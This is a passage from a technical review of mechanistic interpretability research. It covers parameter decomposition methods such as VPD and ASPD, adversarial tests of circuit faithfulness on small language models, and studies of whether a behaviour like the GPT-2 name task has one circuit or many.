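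Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, training could write a new circuit into parts of the model that neither sentence uses. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at each step, so the subcomponents also had to work alongside the original weights. The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the right sport much less likely for one athlete and hardly affected the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative, and it doesn't measure how much the new predictor improves on the old one.

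### The losses of VPD

Random masks can miss combinations of removals that change the output a lot, and this matters more in larger models. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each affect an output, half by +1 and half by −1. Their effects cancel, and random masks typically change the output by only about 3. Removing just the negative ones changes it by 50, but random sampling would almost never try this combination.

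Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging masks. Let D(r) be the difference between the model's predictions with its original weights and with weights masked according to r. They measure this as a KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical. VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = 0.5·L_adv + 0.5·L_rand + 0.0002·L_imp + 0.0001·L_freq + 10⁷·L_Δ

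The first two enforce the demand that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination:

L_rand = average of D(r) over random r
L_adv = maximum of D(r) over all r

Nobody can calculate the true maximum of D, so an optimiser approximates it by adjusting r for a few steps at a time. L_rand keeps training from stalling early on and makes it cover ordinary removals too.

The next loss keeps the number of needed subcomponents low. It adds up the importance values of all subcomponents and averages the result over token positions:

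L_imp = average over positions of Σ_c gᵖ

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the penalty on an importance of 0.01 is only 0.0001, which makes the early stages easy. At p = 0.4, the penalty is 0.16, which pushes the predictor to set small values to exactly zero.

L_freq deals with a gap in the demand for simplicity. If two unrelated mechanisms write along the same direction u, their sum is still a matrix of rank one:

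u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

A single subcomponent can therefore hold both, and L_imp gives no reason to separate them. The remedy is to make frequent use more expensive:

L_freq = average over positions of Σ_c gᵖ · log₂(1 + n_c)

where n_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the whole batch. If one subcomponent with g = 1 serves 8 positions, it adds 8 × log₂9, or about 25, before averaging. Two subcomponents that serve 4 positions each add about 19. L_imp would charge 8 in both cases.

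The last loss, L_Δ, penalizes the part of each matrix that the subcomponents leave out. VPD defines this remainder, Δ, as the original matrix minus all its subcomponents and treats it as an extra component with an importance of 0, so the total equals the original matrix exactly. L_Δ is the average squared entry of Δ, and keeping it small stops the remainder from contributing much to the matrix's output.

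A separate transformer predicts the importance values from the activations at every layer and position, including later ones. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they decomposed. A predictor this powerful could help compute the answer by choosing which subcomponents to switch on, much as frozen gates let a newly trained image classifier do nearly as well as an ordinary one. Bushnaq and colleagues found it trivial to get almost perfect outputs by training with the importance values themselves as masks. They left that loss out because such outputs wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured the model's computation.

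### Ten thousand subcomponents

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. The model uses an average of 205 of these at each position in a text, or between eight and nine per matrix, while each matrix has a rank of up to 768.

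The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks when the remainder Δ is left out. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
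| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Reducing the model to the subcomponents it supposedly needs raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model's loss was after 12 percent of its training. The percentage sounds worse than the rise in loss because most of the improvement in training comes early. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 percent, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. The model does better under random masks than with all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents removed, which suggests that those subcomponents still contribute something. It does much worse under masks chosen to do damage than under random ones.

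VPD used about the same number of subcomponents however many were available, with 6,500 to 7,000 in regular use in each of four runs that had between half and four times the original number. Transcoders used nearly all their features, and many of those added in larger transcoders were narrower versions of existing ones. But VPD's subcomponents vary from run to run. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random seed and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. The researchers aren't sure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions.

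### A lead over transcoders that disappears

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or active parameters. However, they trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce activations layer by layer.

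They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. During training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
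| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has a clear lead, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for. These transcoders fail badly under the other conditions, which suggests that they learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does. VPD's stability across conditions is an advantage if the aim is to explain the model. It is also to be expected, because VPD's training exposes the subcomponents to many kinds of partial replacement.

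To compare how easy the units are to interpret, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When importance values below 0.1 were ignored, the model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, and better than with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

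### Attention spread over several heads

VPD applies to attention in the same way as to MLPs, whereas transcoder graphs usually freeze it. A layer's query matrix is a stack of the query matrices of all its heads, and likewise for keys. A subcomponent of the whole stack reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to every head. The attention score in each head is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

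score = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c·x)(U_cᵀ R U_d)(V_d·x′)

where c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents, x and x′ are the residual stream at the two positions, and R is a rotation that depends on how far apart they are. U_c and U_d here are the parts that belong to the head in question.

Most subcomponents have substantial weights in several heads. This is weak evidence that the computation is spread out, because nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore looked at one behaviour, attending to the previous token. One head in the model's second layer puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token and would normally be considered responsible for this behaviour. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

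Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different information from the previous token, so they may be doing different parts of the task instead of duplicating one another, but the evidence for this is weak.

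The two subcomponents are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, so the pair explains how the model attends to earlier tokens in general, not what it does on a particular input. The query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Each function therefore belongs to a query-key pair, not to the query subcomponent alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have also built graphs of subcomponents for single prompts.

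### Decomposing only part of a model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and someone interested in one behaviour may not need to. But running the method only on the relevant inputs doesn't determine what a subcomponent does on other inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a 12-layer model this way on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and removing the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects on other text.

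Their own method trains on the chosen inputs and on ordinary text at the same time. Each weight matrix has a catch-all component of unlimited rank. On the chosen inputs, an optimiser removes the catch-all in whatever way does the most damage, so the subcomponents have to perform the computation without it. The catch-all stays on for ordinary text, so any mechanism used only on ordinary text ends up there, where it is not penalised.

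In the four-layer model, this method used about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition to find the 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, a language for styling web pages. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on everything else.

In the 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey could erase either completion by removing subcomponents specific to its prompt, with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np". Training hadn't optimised for this and they tried no other pairs, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents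 hold the connection between input and output. However, short memorised sequences like these are an easy case. If a model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method could put one of them in the catch-all and miss it.

### Tying the weights to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published a different approach in September 2026. Their method, ASPD, learns features of the residual stream and components of the weights together. Each feature has a matching component, which switches on only when the feature is active. If s_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the components reproduce the output of a matrix W as

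Wx ≈ Σ_c s_c (v_c·x) u_c

Training minimises the error in this formula plus the error in reconstructing the residual stream from the features. The first error can be measured at the matrix itself, so training it doesn't require backpropagating from the end of a deep model.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They also tested a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their formula, and VPD with this local error added. The table gives the scores for finding the odd one out, where guessing scores 0.20.

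| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local error | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature, and compared the selectivity with that of removing random components. In Qwen3 8B, removing ASPD components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. The features came from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, so the test may favour methods that learn similar features.

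However, ASPD drops the losses that make the components add up to the original weights and keep unneeded components removable in any combination, because those losses had mixed or negative effects on the scores. It therefore gives up two of the four demands, including the one that excludes lookup tables. A component that is easy to interpret and useful for editing may not be part of the original weights in the sense Braun and colleagues intended.

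Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, which added some detail to the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had left open why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second John. In one of these heads, 8.6, Cao and colleagues found a query component and a key component whose removal largely suppresses this attention. The key component receives input from a duplicate token head and an induction head.

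Yan, Huang and colleagues also had trouble with VPD in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). When they used VPD's original losses to replace a single matrix, the result wasn't accurate enough to include in their circuit comparison. VPD has at least six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, so it's hard to tell whether these failures come from the method or the tuning.

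Yan and colleagues' own method approximates each matrix as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one path with few connections at either end. The method needed less than 1 percent of the data that the trained alternatives used, and its circuits had fewer connections for the same accuracy. They tested it on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. But one side of each matrix usually connects to the residual stream, whose coordinates we could rotate without changing the model's outputs, so the number of connections on that side depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

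### Grouping, simplicity and scale

A subcomponent lies within one matrix, while a mechanism may involve several. In toy networks, researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by minimising

Σᵢ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is active, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming the active groups, and the second is the cost of describing what they contain. Merging two subcomponents that always occur together saves a name. Merging two that seldom do means describing both whenever either is active. The result depends on α, which the researchers didn't tune carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

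This grouping considers only subcomponents that are active at the same position, so it can fail to group the two halves of an induction circuit, which work at different positions. Training may also be too strict because the grouping happens only afterward. If a mechanism consists of two subcomponents, we should only need to be able to remove them together, but VPD requires that we can also remove either one alone.

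There is also no principled measure of simplicity. APD counts ranks and layers, VPD uses rank-one subcomponents and penalizes frequent use, and Yan and colleagues count connections. These measures all describe the weights, but the aim is to understand the computation. Two simple subcomponents that write to the same neuron can have a complicated joint effect, because the neuron's nonlinearity acts on their sum. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that such interactions are simpler than they could be, but they regard measuring simplicity as an open problem.

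The largest language model fully decomposed under all four demands is still the one with 67 million parameters. Researchers have applied the targeted version to a model about the size of GPT-2 small, but only for two short prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance predictor and possibly more steps in the search for damaging masks, so the compute required may grow faster than the model.

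## Testing a pathway against the worst choice of removals

VPD estimates which subcomponents a model needs for all its predictions on a text, and the model tends to need hundreds even for a simple prompt. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this set further. They found that the pathway they get depends heavily on how they test the parts they leave out.

### Six parts or 150

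Their main example is the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this prompt alone. One loss falls as the probability of "her" after "lost" rises, and another penalises importance, as in VPD's own training. The subcomponents whose values stay above zero are the nodes of the graph.

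The researchers built two graphs this way. For the first, they used the importance values directly as masks, so training always removed all the unimportant subcomponents at once. For the second, they used random masks and adversarial masks, which an optimiser chose to make "her" as unlikely as possible.

The first graph has six subcomponents and the second has 150. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun for each graph under each of the three kinds of mask. The last row is for a similar prompt about a prince.

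| Pronoun | Full model | Subcomponents in graph | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.586 | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| her | 0.586 | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| his | 0.512 | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

By the usual standard of sufficiency, the six subcomponents explain the prediction very well. With only these six, at the same positions, the model also predicts "her" in a new prompt, "The lady lost her crown". Only the adversarial masks show that something important is missing. Random masks aren't a good substitute, because a graph of 14 subcomponents that the researchers pruned with random masks also fell below 0.0005.

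The difference in size is partly due to the settings. The penalty on importance was about 11 times as heavy for the graph of six as for the graph of 150, so a lighter penalty might have left more than six. The larger graph isn't complete either, since adversarial masks lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The adversarial searches used in pruning ran for only four steps, and a longer search might do more damage.

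### What the six parts leave out

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One starts at "princess" and goes through two subcomponents of the first MLP. The second of these is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts such as scientific writing. Attention in the last layer then carries to the position of "lost" the information that the subject is female, and an output subcomponent there raises the probability of "her". When the researchers removed this output subcomponent from the full model, the top prediction became "his". The query and key subcomponents that direct the attention are active on almost every token, so the information seems to arrive through the model's general mechanism for attending to the previous token.

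The other pathway starts at "lost" and goes through two subcomponents of the third MLP. The first responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on "do" and the first "like" but not on the second "like". The second makes object pronouns more likely. ("Her" is possessive in this sentence, but the same token also serves as an object pronoun.)

The two strongest pathways in the graph of 150 subcomponents are almost exactly the same as those in the graph of six. The small graph is therefore right about the main routes, but not everything it leaves out is irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

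Suppose the only possible words are "her" and "the", and the main pathways give "her" a logit of 2 and "the" a logit of 0. Some other parts of the model add 5 to the logit of "the", and others subtract 5 from it. The full model and the main pathways alone both give "her" a probability of 88 percent. But if we remove only the parts that subtract, "the" has a logit of 5 and the probability of "her" falls to 5 percent. An explanation that omits the parts that subtract therefore gives the right probability only if the parts they cancel are also removed.

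This would also explain why the graph of 150 gives "her" a probability of 1.000 with everything else removed. If we keep the parts that subtract from the logit of "the" and remove those that add to it, that logit is −5 and "her" is almost certain. This can happen because the loss favors a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's 0.586. A circuit that outperforms the model may therefore be missing something, but the overshoot alone doesn't distinguish the fragile graph from the more robust one.

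### The prince and the bracket

The adversarial graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them appear at the same positions among the 150 in the princess graph. The shared subcomponents include the pathway from the verb. The prince graph lacks the subcomponents that carry the information about a female subject. Its penalty on importance was lighter, so its larger size doesn't show that "his" takes more computation than "her".

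Pruning without an adversary again leaves six subcomponents in two pathways. Four of them carry information from "prince". These four are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something counteracts it. If so, part of the explanation for "his" is the absence of a signal, which a graph of active parts can't show.

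A second case gives better evidence that adversarial masks are useful, because it includes a check against the full model. In the text "< u , v >", the model has to use the opening bracket to predict the closing one after "v". It gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the adversarial graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. The researchers removed the subcomponents that write the output of second-layer attention at the position of "v".

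In the full model, this lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, so attention in this layer clearly matters. In the graph with importance values as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the layer did nothing. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

The graph also suggests that this layer brings information about the bracket forward to "v", which helps activate a third-layer query for an opening bracket. Removing the third layer's attention output from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not which kind.

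Pruning the bracket graph without an adversary left 14 subcomponents, and the resulting graph also failed completely under adversarial masks. The penalty was only twice as heavy as for the 158-subcomponent graph, so the settings are less likely to explain the difference in size than in the princess case.

In a post about this work, Bushnaq and colleagues say it casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove parts at random or look for the most parts they can remove without changing the output. The concern is reasonable, but their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and other kinds of parts may not have the problem to the same degree. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports related evidence from transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, where small circuits explain performance on a task but don't seem to match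 the model's own computation.

An adversary can choose the inputs instead of the removals. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They used ordinary resampling for everything outside the circuit. On the worst inputs, the name and docstring circuits did not behave like the model. This test finds failures that an average score hides, but it can miss parts whose effects cancel on every input.

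### Why sufficiency is not enough

More generally, showing that a few parts are sufficient is weak evidence because anyone can invent sufficient parts. The lookup table mentioned earlier is the extreme case, with a separate invented component for each input.

Take a network that computes y = x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (1, 1). The table shows made-up components for two inputs.

| Input | Correct output | Invented component | Output with this component alone | Output with both invented components |
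|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (0, 4) | 4 | 13 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 11 |

A last component of (−2, −3), supposedly never needed, brings the total to (1, 1). This decomposition wrongly implies that the first output depends only on x₂ and the second only on x₁, but it passes every test that removes all the supposedly unneeded components together. It fails if we leave one of them in place, because the output for the first input rises from 4 to 13.

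Explanations of single inputs may not combine. In the same example, each invented component works for its own input, but keeping both gives the wrong answer for both inputs. The true components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), do combine. Only the first is needed for the input (3, 0) and only the second for (0, 2), and keeping both still gives the right answers, 3 and 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts in this way to explain a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. They aren't sure their decomposition is robust enough for this.

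### How strict should the test be?

Requiring that any combination be removable has a drawback, illustrated by the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing both canceling terms doesn't change the output, but removing only one makes it wrong whenever x is positive.

If an adversary can remove one term and keep the other, the circuit must therefore include both to pass the test. The guarantee for replacement values in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is more lenient here, because the values of all parts outside the circuit come from the same input. The two terms still cancel, so x alone passes. Which answer is better depends on the purpose, since the two terms together add nothing to the output, but editing only one of them changes it.

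Interference causes a more serious problem. If a model stores more mechanisms than it has neurons, the mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally averages out, but an adversary choosing what to remove can keep only the noise that pushes the output one way. An explanation that most people would accept can then fail the test.

Interference of this kind occurs in trained models. In the one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" favours the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections normally outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all connections between the model's tokens, features and outputs raised the loss by only 0.01. Turner and colleagues didn't run an adversarial test, but an adversary would have many nearly irrelevant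 connections to choose from.

Bushnaq and colleagues deal with this by limiting the adversary. When they evaluate the decomposition as a whole, the adversary has to make the same choice for every text in a batch. A choice that exploits random noise on one text is unlikely to do much damage on the others, whereas a real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many. They can't do this for a single prompt, such as the one about the princess, so they let the adversary choose only among subcomponents that the decomposition had already marked as important somewhere in the prompt, and give the rest random masks.

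Even with a shared choice, the decomposition isn't very robust. The table shows how far the model's predictions on a batch of 128 texts move from the original ones as the adversary gets more optimisation steps.

| Optimisation steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most about 10.8. After 320 steps, the masked model is far worse than one that guesses at random. The same choice of removals did this to 128 texts at once, so noise in single texts is unlikely to explain all of the result. These figures don't establish a worst case, because more damaging choices may exist that the optimiser didn't find.

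The researchers think much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't aim for complete robustness and admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone might want to make, and on which inputs. For example, someone might try to erase the model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only for that subject. The model's output on other text should then stay the same. A bizarre combination of removals that could break the model would matter little if nobody was likely to choose it. The researchers also concede that the supposedly unused mechanisms are slightly involved in the output, so a description without them is only mostly faithful.

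This standard is sensible for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend on what people plan to do with the model. It may also be too lenient for an automated search, such as the optimiser that found the fragile graph of six subcomponents, because a search can try millions of combinations that a person never would.

The researchers tried one edit, in which they took a subcomponent active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its writing direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". This worked without any training and had only modest effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better tradeoff between making the change and avoiding side effects. The researchers picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result is weak evidence about harder edits.

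### From a graph to an algorithm

A graph that survived every adversary would still not be an algorithm. It would tell us which subcomponents matter, but we couldn't use it to calculate the output without running the model. The adversary tests only the nodes, while the edges come from a separate calculation. The edge from subcomponent s to subcomponent t is

edge(s → t) = gₛ · aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

where gₛ is the importance of s, and aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two subcomponents. To measure only the direct effect, the researchers block the gradient through all other subcomponents.

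This number measures how strongly s influenced t on one prompt, not how t depends on s in general. Suppose t receives 2 from each of two subcomponents, a and b, and computes ReLU(a + b − 3). Its value is 1, and if both importance values are 1, both edges are 2. If t computed a + b − 3 without ReLU, its value and both edges would be the same. But if a and b were both 0, the first version would give 0 and the second −3. We can't tell from the graph which of the two functions the network uses.

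The edges also rely on gradients, which can give the wrong size for an effect when a head's attention is saturated. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* therefore calls an attribution graph "a rough approximation" of how strongly the subcomponents interact.

To turn the graph into an algorithm, researchers would have to replace each edge with a rule for calculating the later activation from the earlier ones. This should be fairly easy for the matrices that lead into an MLP or produce queries, keys and values, because apart from normalisation their inputs are weighted sums of the outputs of earlier subcomponents. The hard cases come after the neurons and attention heads, where many subcomponents can interact nonlinearly.

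Bushnaq and colleagues give one reason to expect these interactions to be manageable. If an MLP contains both a mechanism for locating the Eiffel Tower and one for adding months, training should discourage the two from interacting, since each would interfere with the other. As a first check, they estimated how often each pair of subcomponents makes large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. In the first MLP, most pairs interacted far less than a subcomponent does with itself. Many of the exceptions were pairs within the same group or pairs that included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second MLP had many more strong interactions, which the researchers think may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

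## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

More than one circuit can pass the same test. If several quite different circuits explain a behaviour equally well, finding one of them doesn't establish how the network produces it.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they tried both finding a circuit and then working out its algorithm, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both strategies led to many valid explanations. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction on the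 same network. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with the size of the network.

Four neurons are enough to show how this happens. The following network checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄

It answers "different" if y is above ¼.

| Inputs | From h₁ and h₂ | From h₃ and h₄ | y |
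|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two pairs of neurons have no neurons in common, and either pair gives the right answer on every input when the other is set to zero. The first pair compares the inputs, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Even h₁ alone has more than one interpretation, since it could detect that x₁ is larger than x₂ or that x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The two interpretations differ only on inputs that the network never receives.

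### Two circuits for the name task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, so each circuit had to work when the rest of the model was set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On the name task, this gave one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Chen and colleagues count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, so the model has about 32,500 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many as the two circuits do. On other grammar and coding tasks, the overlap was between 5 and 11 percent. Changing only the random seed,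 without the penalty, gave an overlap of 18.5 percent on the name task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side and, unlike backup heads, are active whenever the model runs normally. But another of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, it chose the right name only 46.2 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. In the four-neuron network, either pair still gives correct answers after the other is removed. The second circuit in GPT-2 small evidently can't take over in this way. Either it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or other parts of the model overwhelm it once the first circuit is gone.

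The researchers also ran the search 20 times, producing circuits with an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6 percent. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. A small overlap is expected, since adding more circuits can never increase the number of shared edges, but if the searches had picked edges at random, there would almost certainly have been none. With everything except these 11 edges set to zero, the model still chooses the right name more than 90 percent of the time. All 20 circuits therefore contain the same small circuit that nearly does the task by itself, which is evidence against their being 20 separate mechanisms.

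### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found a single chain of three edges. The input feeds the first MLP, the first MLP feeds the values of head 10.7, and head 10.7 feeds the output. This chain gives the right name 86.7 percent of the time.

The chain's wiring suggests how it solves the task. The queries and keys of head 10.7 receive nothing from the prompt, so the head can't tell one position from another and presumably attends to all of them equally. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of any name it attends to. John occurs twice in the prompt and Mary once, so the head should lower John's logit about twice as much, which leaves Mary's logit higher. If this is right, the chain solves the task differently from the full model, in which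 other heads find Mary and raise her logit while 10.7 lowers it.

The researchers also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of these | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge does almost nothing, but removing a second does nearly all the damage. They take this as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. But the pattern is strange for a chain, because removing any one edge breaks the chain and removing another should do no further harm.

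Each edge also belongs to other routes, which might explain some of these results, but is unlikely to explain those for the last two edges. Once head 10.7 loses its connection to the output, it can only act through the last two MLPs and the heads of the final layer. Removing one input to its values would then have to reduce accuracy from 99.8 to 31.6 percent through those few parts. It is also odd that the first MLP can lose its direct input from the tokens without consequence, since it was the only MLP whose removal hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The table would make sense if any two of the three edges were enough for the task, but that can't be true of edges in a chain. Without an explanation, the table is weak evidence about which edges matter.

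Other results suggest that the chain does matter, at least to these circuits. Removing it from the 20 circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a search that wasn't allowed to use the three edges never found a circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. The search succeeded only when the researchers divided the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. However, this makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and the second name in the other, so a circuit for either group doesn't need to detect which name is repeated.

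### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that most tasks should have many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs, a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts, and there may be far more circuits than distinguishable sums. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If each edge adds a whole number between 0 and 100 to one logit, the total can take only 1,001 values, so many circuits must have exactly the same effect.

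In general, take circuits with s edges out of E, where no edge changes an output by more than B. Two circuits must agree to within δ on all of D outputs if

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose the edges. If enough circuits agree, at least two of them must have little overlap.

However, D grows with the number of prompts. In the example, two prompts have about a million possible results, more than the number of circuits, so counting no longer guarantees a match. The proof treats each head and each MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The right side of the formula is at least 2ᴰ, so the guarantee fails by the time there are 156 logits to match, such as those of two names on 78 prompts. Dividing the model into more edges raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

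Two circuits that agree may also both be wrong. To show that the circuits are faithful, the proof assumes that pruning always changes each logit by less than half the gap between the logits of the model's top two answers. Taken literally, this means that every circuit, even one with no edges, gives the model's answer. The proof also assumes that the effects of edges add up, which the interactions in the name circuit contradict. The argument makes it plausible that many circuits agree on a few outputs, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many faithful circuits for a whole task.

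### One mechanism, found in many forms

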